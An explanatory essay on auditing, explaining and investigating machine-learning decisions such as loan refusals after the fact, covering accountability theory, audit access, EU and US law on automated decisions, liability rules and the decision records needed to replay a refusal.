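# Inspecting and auditing machine-learning decisions after the fact as a basis for accountability

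## What accountability asks of a deployed model

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or bail. A computer derives the rules of such a model from past examples, such as records of whether earlier borrowers repaid, instead of a person writing them by hand. Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning they materially affect a person's money, work, liberty, health, housing or public benefits. When one goes wrong, the person it hurts, a court or a regulator may want to know what happened and who should answer for it. Post-hoc inspection means examining the model, its records or its outputs afterwards to find out. How much inspection can contribute to accountability depends first on what accountability is.

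In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank buys a model from a software company. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, and the software company is the provider, which built it. In other cases, one organisation may be both. The model uses the facts in an application form and a credit file to estimate the risk that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20 percent, unless a loan officer intervenes. One applicant's estimated risk is 23 percent. The officer does not intervene, and the bank sends a letter of refusal.

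### The actor and the forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. He wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether an organisation was subject to accountability at all, since in political talk the word often means little more than decent conduct. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Here the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a judge, a financial regulator or an ombudsman (an official who looks into complaints).

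The definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. A bank that posted its model's code on a website would be transparent, but it would not yet have accounted to anybody, because nobody in particular would have the task of examining the code and the bank would have no questions to answer. Consulting customers before the launch would not count either, because accounting comes after the fact, although Bovens adds that actors who expect to face questions often adjust their conduct beforehand.

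Scholars disagree about the last part, the consequences. Some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information, but prefers the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and adds that the judgement should lead to changes in the system, a step most accounts leave out. A drawback of the milder wording is that if embarrassment counts as a consequence, nearly any organisation that appears in the press is accountable, even though a little-known lender may have little to fear from a bad headline.

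A forum needs four things to hold someone accountable, according to a formula by the political scientist Johan Olsen that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes: facts about what happened and what caused it, a standard for judging the conduct, someone who has to answer, and the power to impose consequences. Inspecting a model can supply the facts and sometimes helps to identify who should answer, but it cannot supply the standard or the power. A regulator with a perfect reconstruction of the bank's refusal would still need a rule that the bank had broken and a penalty it could impose.

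### Why nobody answers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised all four for machine learning and combined them with Bovens's account of accountability as a relation.

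The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose act caused the harm. Machine learning adds more contributors. When a bank builds a lending model, one group collects the data, another turns the question of whether to lend into something a computer can learn, and a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best. The model may also use a ready-made component from a company that doesn't know the bank exists. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through this chain as difficult but technically possible. Bovens, writing about ministries and agencies, describes a shortcut, which is to hold the whole organisation to account without first working out which official did what. This gives a loan applicant someone to sue but doesn't explain what went wrong.

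In 1996, programmers could excuse software errors by calling them inevitable "bugs". The excuse is more plausible now, since everyone expects a statistical model to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting tumours that is 94 percent accurate in testing and in use. Its developers can tell each patient whose tumour was missed that the miss falls within the expected 6 percent. If the forum rejects that answer, the developers can call the case a bug, and if it rejects that too, they can go back to the error rate. A bank could answer every refused applicant in the same way. But the error rate results from human choices, because somebody decided that 94 percent was accurate enough to put the system into use.

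People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise places responsibility on the people who supply, buy and use the system. Kun, however, sometimes describes the AI as the agent that a forum should question and sanction, and according to *Follow the Norm* (2026), users increasingly treat AI systems as accountable persons. The loan case supports Busuioc's view, because the model, however capable, has no money to compensate the applicant and no banking licence to lose.

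Ownership without liability means claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues report that providers cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of machines such as self-driving cars shift blame onto the user. One remedy they favour is strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it without proof of fault. The applicant would not have to show that anyone was careless, but would probably still have to show that the system caused the loss.

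### Kinds of opacity

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, added a fifth barrier, opacity, to these four. Opacity covers several conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish these conditions in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*.

A bank may keep its model secret, either by not telling applicants that it exists or by not revealing how it works. Disclosure solves this problem. A model may also require expertise to understand, in which case disclosure helps only readers who know programming and statistics. Neither condition is unique to machine learning, as Selbst and Barocas point out; a committee of bankers can also make decisions in secret.

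A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. A person can follow a model if they can simulate it, working out in their head what output a given input would produce. Four mathematical properties affect how hard this is. In a linear model, every extra $1,000 of debt adds the same amount to the estimated risk. In a monotonic model, more debt may change the estimate by a lot or a little, but always in the same direction. In a continuous model, a small change in debt never makes the estimate jump. The fourth property is dimensionality, the number of variables, and people cannot picture a relationship among more than three. No one can simulate a model with 300 variables in which the effect of debt rises, falls and jumps depending on the other 299.

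The last condition, which Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitiveness, can remain after all the opacity has gone. Suppose the bank finds that the estimate rose from 18 to 23 percent because the applicant filled in the form after midnight. The rule is clear and may even predict default, but nobody can say why it works or, therefore, whether it is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Selbst and Barocas argue that people normally use intuition to judge whether a rule is acceptable, and that developers value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that intuition misses. They add that insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much, because the true causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

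One proposal is to examine how the developers arrived at the model, including which options they considered, which they dropped, and what constraints they faced. This seems right but incomplete. Good documentation can show that the developers took care, but they may still have adopted a bad rule.

### Explanations, audits and investigations

Examining a model after the fact can mean explaining, auditing or investigating it. An explanation is an account of why the model produced a certain output. Some laws require lenders to give reasons for their decisions. An audit is a systematic examination of a system against stated criteria, by someone able to report unfavourable findings. It usually covers many decisions, for example to find out whether a bank refuses women more often than men. An investigation traces a harm back to its causes, using whatever evidence turns up, including interviews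 and emails. Writers use these terms loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit", which can refer to anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an audit retrospective if it evaluates what a system did, and prospective if it takes place before deployment or uses situations that have not arisen. One inquiry can include both. An auditor who comes in after the refusal can study the bank's past decisions and then test the model on hypothetical applicants.

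Audits also differ in who conducts them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation, and an external auditor comes from outside it. Cen and Alur use "external" only for outsiders whom the organisation hires, and call regulators, journalists and non-profits third-party auditors when it has not hired them. A hired auditor has a client to please, while an uninvited one may get very little access. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would not call a product team's check of its own work an audit, and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" instead.

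As for access, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate three main levels:

- **Black-box access** is permission to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- **White-box access** is permission to examine the model's parameters (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity.
- **Outside-the-box access** is permission to see what surrounds the model, such as training data, documents and code, and in practice to talk to the staff who know about them.

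These kinds of access do not form a single scale, because an auditor could have every parameter of the bank's model without knowing where the training data came from. How much access an audit needs is disputed, but in practice auditors often get little. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa says that a company under financial audit has to hand over its data, whereas AI auditors typically work from outside without the company's cooperation.

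### Five places to look for the cause

The cause of the applicant's refusal may lie in any of five places, and each needs a different kind of inspection. A decision record is the stored inputs, model version, settings, output and human action for one decision. A replay is a rerun of the same model version on the recorded inputs to reproduce the output.

| Place | What might have happened | What could reach it |
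|---|---|---|
| Input data | The credit file lists a default by someone else with the same name | The decision record, side by side with the applicant's own papers |
| Software | A piece of code turns a blank income field into an income of zero | Source code and logs, with a replay |
| Learned function | The model attaches far too much risk to a recent change of address | Black-box queries, and white-box access for the internal mechanism |
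| Training data and target | The developers used only old borrowers from one region, or counted any payment a month late as a "default" | Outside-the-box access |
| Threshold and human use | The bank set the limit at 20 percent without studying the alternatives, and its officers never step in | Policies, logs of officers' actions, interviews |

An auditor can query the model to learn whether an error in the credit file affected the decision, but not to discover the error itself, because the model may process a false entry exactly as its developers intended. If the auditor submits the corrected file and the estimate falls to 17 percent, the refusal depended on the mistake.

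If the auditor's replay includes the faulty income code, it will reproduce the fault and return the same 23 percent. The match is evidence that the record is genuine, but not that the output was right. To catch the fault, somebody has to read the code or compare the application form with the numbers that reached the model.

A software fault and a badly learned function can also look the same from outside, since both appear only as odd outputs for certain inputs. Casper and colleagues list among the weaknesses of black-box access that it does not let an auditor study a system's components separately. The difference matters for accountability because the bank's own engineers may have written the income code, while the learned function came from the provider.

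The fourth place has the most varied faults. De Laat's list includes labels that reflect the prejudice of whoever assigned them, groups with too few or too inaccurate records, and coarse variables such as neighbourhood that stand in for race. Outside-the-box access lets auditors trace a problem to choices like these. But Cen and Alur caution that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method, so a suspicious dataset does not prove that the finished model is at fault. An auditor who finds one still has to test the model.

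The threshold and the officer are outside the model. Busuioc argues that where a model informs a human decision, a forum has to examine how the model produced its output and what people did with it. An audit of the model alone would not reveal that a bank's officers approve exceptions for some customers and never for others.

A decision often has no single cause. The applicant would have received the loan if the threshold had been 25 percent instead of 20, and perhaps also if the credit file had been correct. Which of these facts counts as "the cause" depends partly on what the forum thinks the bank should have done. *FunnelAudit* (2026) therefore separates causal responsibility from moral or legal blame. An inspector can establish that a threshold of 25 percent would have changed the outcome, but the forum has to judge whether the bank was wrong to choose 20 percent.

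### Two measures over many decisions

Some failings are invisible in a single case. Two measures that auditors compute over many decisions are calibration and the impact ratio.

Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and the rate at which the event occurs. A model is calibrated if, for every value *r*, the share of people who default among those with an estimate of *r* is itself *r*:

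P(default | estimate = *r*) = *r*

If the bank lends to 1,000 people whose estimated risk of default is 20 percent, about 200 of them should default. If 350 do, the model understates the risk at that level. The bank can check calibration directly only among the people it lent to, because it does not observe whether those it refused would have repaid. Calibration also does not establish whether a particular applicant would repay. Among 1,000 applicants with an estimated risk of 23 percent, a perfectly calibrated model implies that about 770 would repay. The refused applicant may well be one of them, even if the model is working as designed.

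The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the bank approves 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

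The ratio does not show why the rates differ, and it is unreliable when the numbers are small. If the bank's true approval rate were about 45 percent for both groups, a gap of ten or more approvals between 100 men and 100 women would turn up by chance about one time in six. For this reason, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. They compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which the other side has the burden of overturning. If the presumption is that the bank treats men and women alike, 50 approvals against 40 would not overturn it by the usual scientific standard, though it might be enough to make a regulator ask for more data.

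Even a solid finding needs somebody to act on it. Metaxa, in the Penn Engineering interview, describes one of the earliest known audits of this type. American Airlines had built SABRE, a system that travel agents used to book flights, and rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results. They compiled the evidence, and in 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation. The president of American Airlines more or less replied that of course the system favoured the company, which had developed it for that reason, so the facts were hardly in dispute. The practice became unlawful only when the Board used its rule-making power to ban it. Diakopoulos, writing in November 2026, says that audits in general produce information that a forum has to understand, use and apply, but do not guarantee accountability.

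## What the law lets people demand after a decision

European law lets a refused applicant ask which personal data went into the decision and how the organisation used them. American law requires a lender to state its principal reasons for refusing. Regulators can often demand more, including documents, data and interviews with staff. Individuals usually receive an account of how the model reached its score. This can reveal a wrong entry in a credit file, but it seldom shows why the model treats that entry as it does or whether the lender chose a sensible threshold.

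### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most here. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences the organisation expects.

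Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". If a loan officer has the power to intervene but never does, the bank's refusals probably still fall under Article 22. If the officer reconsiders every file, they probably don't, and the bank might then no longer have to explain the model's logic, even though human review is supposed to protect the applicant.

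Article 22 is also hard to apply when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

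In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that knew how the score was produced would owe no explanation, and the lender would owe one but generally lack the information to give it. The ruling addresses this instance of the problem of many hands by placing the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information.

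The next case was about how much that company has to disclose. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing this finding asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

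According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied this guidance and ordered a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks.

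In the loan case, the bank might have to write that without the recorded default the estimate would have been 17 percent instead of 23. This explanation identifies a real cause, and an applicant who knows that the default belongs to someone else with the same name can have it corrected. An applicant who left the income field blank might also discover a software fault, because the explanation would show that the bank had used an income of zero. Applicants would not learn why a change of address raises the estimate so much, how the developers chose their training data, or why the limit is 20 percent.

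The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story made up afterwards, but the company writes the account itself and may get it wrong. Under the ruling, an outsider sees the underlying material when the company claims secrecy. If the company claims no secrecy and sends a fluent but mistaken explanation, the error may go unnoticed unless the person complains and a regulator investigates.

The EU's rules could still change. The CJEU read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to alter that reading. A package of amendments to the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The United Kingdom has already changed its rules, and since 5 February 2026 organisations there may generally make significant automated decisions if they offer safeguards, including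 information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out because they are not "solely" automated. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, except the ones listed under critical infrastructure.

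The person gets an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements" of the decision. This may be less detailed than what the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires, but it covers the human part of the decision, which an account of the model's logic leaves out. A bank might try to meet the requirement by writing that the estimate exceeded the limit, chiefly because of a default and a recent move, and that an officer saw no reason for an exception. The deployer must provide the explanation, so the difficulty in the SCHUFA case could return whenever a bank doesn't know how its provider's model works.

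Two other articles support the right. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, to assign oversight to competent people, and to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Six months is short for a dispute. An applicant who first spends a year corresponding with the bank may find the log deleted, unless another law required the bank to keep it.

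These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The postponement covers credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. The law's recitals, published in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. As of December 2026, Articles 12 and 26 do not yet bind a bank that uses a lending model.

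Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement does not mention it, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. People probably cannot use it yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The act will also exempt high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installs a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could remain exempt from these rules indefinitely.

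Regulators have much stronger powers than individuals. The amended act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data and explain its system, and appoint independent auditors. It can enforce these demands with periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover or income. This comes close to full outside-the-box access. But the office's remit is narrow, mainly covering systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The bank's model would normally fall to a national authority. These authorities can obtain documents and training data, but under Article 74 they can demand source code only if it is necessary and if testing and documents have proved insufficient.

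### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

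The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that oversees Regulation B, applied this requirement to machine learning in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 says that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. Circular 2023-03 adds that a lender may not tick the closest item on a sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so circulars are a weak basis for a demand. But these two only interpret the statute and Regulation B, which would require specific and accurate reasons even without them.

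Choosing the principal reasons takes a calculation, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one. A lender with a points system may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Or it may compare the applicant with everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 120 points and the applicant has 90:

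| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant falls short by 15 points on debt, 10 on payment history and 8 on residence. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12, 5 and 18. A lender that reports two reasons would name debt and payment history under the first comparison, and residence and debt under the second. Both notices are lawful and describe the same model accurately. The "principal reason" therefore depends partly on the comparison group, and an applicant who spends a year improving the wrong factor might still be rejected.

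The notice can also be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or why it matters. If a model penalises people who apply after midnight, and this was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must disclose it even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, but the lender need not defend it. Selbst and Barocas argue that the credit notice laws and the GDPR both deal with rules that people cannot read, and do little to establish whether a rule is justifiable.

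Official inspection goes further. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes how financial regulators routinely send examiners into lenders, without waiting for a complaint or a suspicion. The agency that enforces the ban on employment discrimination, by contrast, acts almost entirely on complaints from individuals, who may not know that a model rejected them. The fair lending regime, however, covers those who grant credit but not companies that only sell credit scores. The CJEU dealt with the corresponding gap in Europe by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision.

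American law has also allowed people to challenge a lending rule by its results. A neutral rule has a disparate impact, in the legal sense, if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine suits opaque models because the challenger can start from a disparity in outcomes without proving that anyone intended it. The lender then has to justify the practice. Black and colleagues report that the CFPB has issued a final rule removing disparate impact liability from Regulation B. The rule changes what the bureau will pursue, but does not settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits, and courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact. A poor impact ratio may therefore still help a private plaintiff, though the CFPB is now much less likely to act on it. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act provides a separate basis for disparate impact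 claims.

From 1 January 2027, California will add duties that go beyond credit. Businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or lending, will have to tell people beforehand. On request, they will have to explain the technology's logic and how it produced the outcome. They will also have to let people opt out, with exceptions.

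### Secret scores in two American courts

In two well-known cases against public bodies, people argued that a secret score violated their constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. They had to rely on the Constitution because no credit statute or law like the GDPR helped them.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and sent Loomis to prison. The maker treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could check his own answers and his criminal record but could not learn how the program weighed them. Chesterman recounts in *AI's “Black Box” Problem* that the trial judge ruled out probation because of the high score.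 The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence, reasoning that other factors supported it and the score was "not determinative". For future cases, it required a written warning about the program's secrecy and the limits of its accuracy.

The outcome is hard to reconcile with a demand to know what caused a decision. If a judge cites a score and then lists other reasons that would have been enough on their own, no outsider can tell whether the sentence would have been the same without the score. The warning is meant to make later judges careful, but it doesn't give defendants anything they can check.

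The Houston teachers had more success in 2017. Their school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate, from pupils' test results, how much each teacher had contributed, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the equations and code secret even from the district, and the teachers' expert testified that nobody could verify a score without them. Each score also depended on the data for all the other teachers, so correcting a mistake in one score meant running the whole analysis again and might change everybody else's result.

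The federal court rejected several of the teachers' claims but let their due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. It did not order SAS to disclose its code. The court reasoned that if a public agency bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for a fair procedure, the remedy is to strike down the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The two sides settled later that year, and no one ever established whether a particular score was wrong, but the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

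The courts reached different results partly because they saw the score's role differently. The Wisconsin court treated it as one consideration among several, while the Houston court saw that it could lead to a teacher losing a job. This gives a public body that wants to keep using a secret model some reason to describe it as merely advisory. Neither case binds private lenders or employers, because the constitutional guarantee of due process generally does not apply to them.

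### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions its software had made about drivers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a collective complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

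*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the official summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities cooperate, reports 171 complainants. It dates the incidents to 2018–2022, whereas Gore-Langton gives 2020–2022. Uber's system blocked some drivers, who then earned nothing through Uber. It temporarily blocked those it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, and blocked others for low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

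The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first violation to a "complete absence of human intervention". Neither the CNIL nor the EDPB reports any finding that the fraud software was inaccurate or that a particular driver was innocent. Neither finding was necessary under the law as the authority applied it, because even a perfectly accurate system would have violated Article 22.

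Proving that no human took part was much easier than proving a fault in the model would have been, because an investigator needs to know only the procedure, not what the model learned. The drawback is that a driver wrongly accused of making detours still doesn't know what triggered the accusation. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and the EDPB confirms that the violations have ended.

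### Liability when nobody can trace the cause

Someone who sues for compensation ordinarily has to prove what went wrong and that it caused the harm. This may be impossible for any outsider when the model is opaque. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the problem by moving part of the burden of proof to the company that made the system. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

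If an AI-controlled infusion pump gives a patient an overdose, the patient first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It presumes the same if the patient shows that the pump breached a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

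A further presumption applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The patient then only has to show that whatever they cannot prove is likely, and the court presumes it. According to the directive's recitals, the patient does not have to explain how the AI works or why it makes proof so hard. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and is best placed to do so if it can reconstruct what the pump did.

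However, the directive is of little use for most consequential decisions. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim, so neither the applicant whom the bank refused nor a rejected job candidate would get compensation. People can claim mainly against the manufacturer, not against an organisation that used a sound product badly. A court can penalise a company for withholding evidence it has, but perhaps not for failing to disclose logs it never made.

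A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have brought similar rules on disclosure and presumptions to claims based on fault, which could have helped more people in the applicant's position. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That leaves the applicant with a claim for damages under the GDPR. The applicant has to prove that the organisation broke the regulation and that the breach caused a loss. The organisation then escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

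Some would go further and drop the search for causes. Under outcome-based liability, whoever deploys or supplies a system pays for the harm it does, however the harm came about. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which is one form of this. It spares victims a technical dispute they would probably lose, and it gives the company, which has the best access to the system, a financial reason to find and repair faults. Chesterman points to a precedent in medicine, where regulators approve drugs that do well in clinical trials even if nobody fully understands how they work.

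He doubts that the precedent carries over to legal decisions, which are supposed to rest on an individual assessment rather than on what usually happens in similar cases. It would also be hard to apply in practice, because an overdose is plainly a bad outcome but a refused loan may not be. If the model is well calibrated, most applicants refused at an estimated risk of 23 percent would have repaid, but no one can say which. A court therefore could not make the bank compensate only the good borrowers it had turned away, and making it compensate everyone refused at that level of risk would in effect forbid such refusals.

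Companies can also game rules that are based only on outcomes. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote software that made its cars appear cleaner in official emissions tests than they were on the road. The published test results would not have explained the difference. Compensation can also leave a fault in place. If paying the few people who sue costs less than an investigation, a company may pay them and not investigate, and code that reads a blank income field as zero will keep doing so for applicants who never find out.

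## The records needed to reconstruct a decision

A regulator's power to demand a bank's records is of little use if the bank never made them. A model does not store a record of its estimates by itself, and whatever the bank fails to save at the time of a decision is often lost as the credit agency corrects the applicant's file, engineers rewrite the code, and the bank retrains the model on newer borrowers. An investigator who runs today's model on today's file learns what the bank would decide now, which may differ from what it decided a year ago.

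### What a decision record contains

For the refused loan applicant, a usable decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Income 0; defaults 1; months at address 2 | The model used these numbers, whatever the form says |
| Sources | Scan of the application form; copy of the credit file as it stood at 10:14 on 3 March | To check the numbers against the documents |
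| Preprocessing code | Version 5.2 | This code turns the documents into numbers and may contain a fault |
| Model version | Version 8 | Retraining changes the estimates |
| Random settings | None | Some models use random numbers, and a replay has to use the same ones |
| Score | 23 percent | The result that a replay should reproduce |
| Threshold | 20 percent, under the policy of 1 January | The bank may have changed its limit since |
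| Human action | Officer opened the case at 10:20:05 and closed it at 10:20:11 without making an exception | To see whether anyone reconsidered the result |

The inputs need the most care. If the bank stores only a link to the credit file and the agency later corrects the file, the link will lead to a version with no default, and the replay will not return 23 percent. The officer's times matter too, because nobody can reconsider an application in six seconds, and a review that short could affect whether the decision counts as solely automated under the GDPR.

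In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) also recommend recording how the system presented its result. An officer who sees "23 percent, limit 20" may act differently from one who sees a red banner marked "reject". They insist on recording what people actually did, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure.

### Replaying the refusal

The investigator first runs the stored numbers through the stored model. If the result is not 23 percent, the record is incomplete or wrong. It may list the wrong model version, omit a setting, or no longer contain the original entries. If the result is 23 percent, the investigator can change one thing at a time.

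Removing the default lowers the estimate to 17 percent, so if the default belongs to someone else with the same name, wrong data changed the outcome.

Suppose the default is genuine, but the applicant left the income field blank. The form and the model's inputs differ, so the fault lies in the code between them, and the bank's engineers have to explain it. With the applicant's real income, the estimate falls to 19 percent.

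If the default is genuine and the applicant really has no income, the inputs are right and the code has handled them correctly, so the 23 percent estimate comes from the learned function. Changing the time at the current address from two months to five years might lower the estimate to 16 percent, which would show how much the recent move affects this applicant's estimate, but not whether the model gives it too much weight. To judge that, the investigator needs to know how often other borrowers who had just moved repaid their loans, and may also need separate methods for explaining a learned function.

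An application can also contain both errors. Correcting either one would have brought the estimate below 20 percent and prevented the refusal, so neither the credit agency nor the bank's engineers can put the whole blame on the other. Without the stored inputs and code versions, each could plausibly blame the other entirely.

### Inscrutability as a design choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, blames the people who build and run a system when nobody can work out what it did. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, he argues, and others can examine the reasons for that decision by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them. He doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, because aviation software is complex and still comes with strong safety guarantees.

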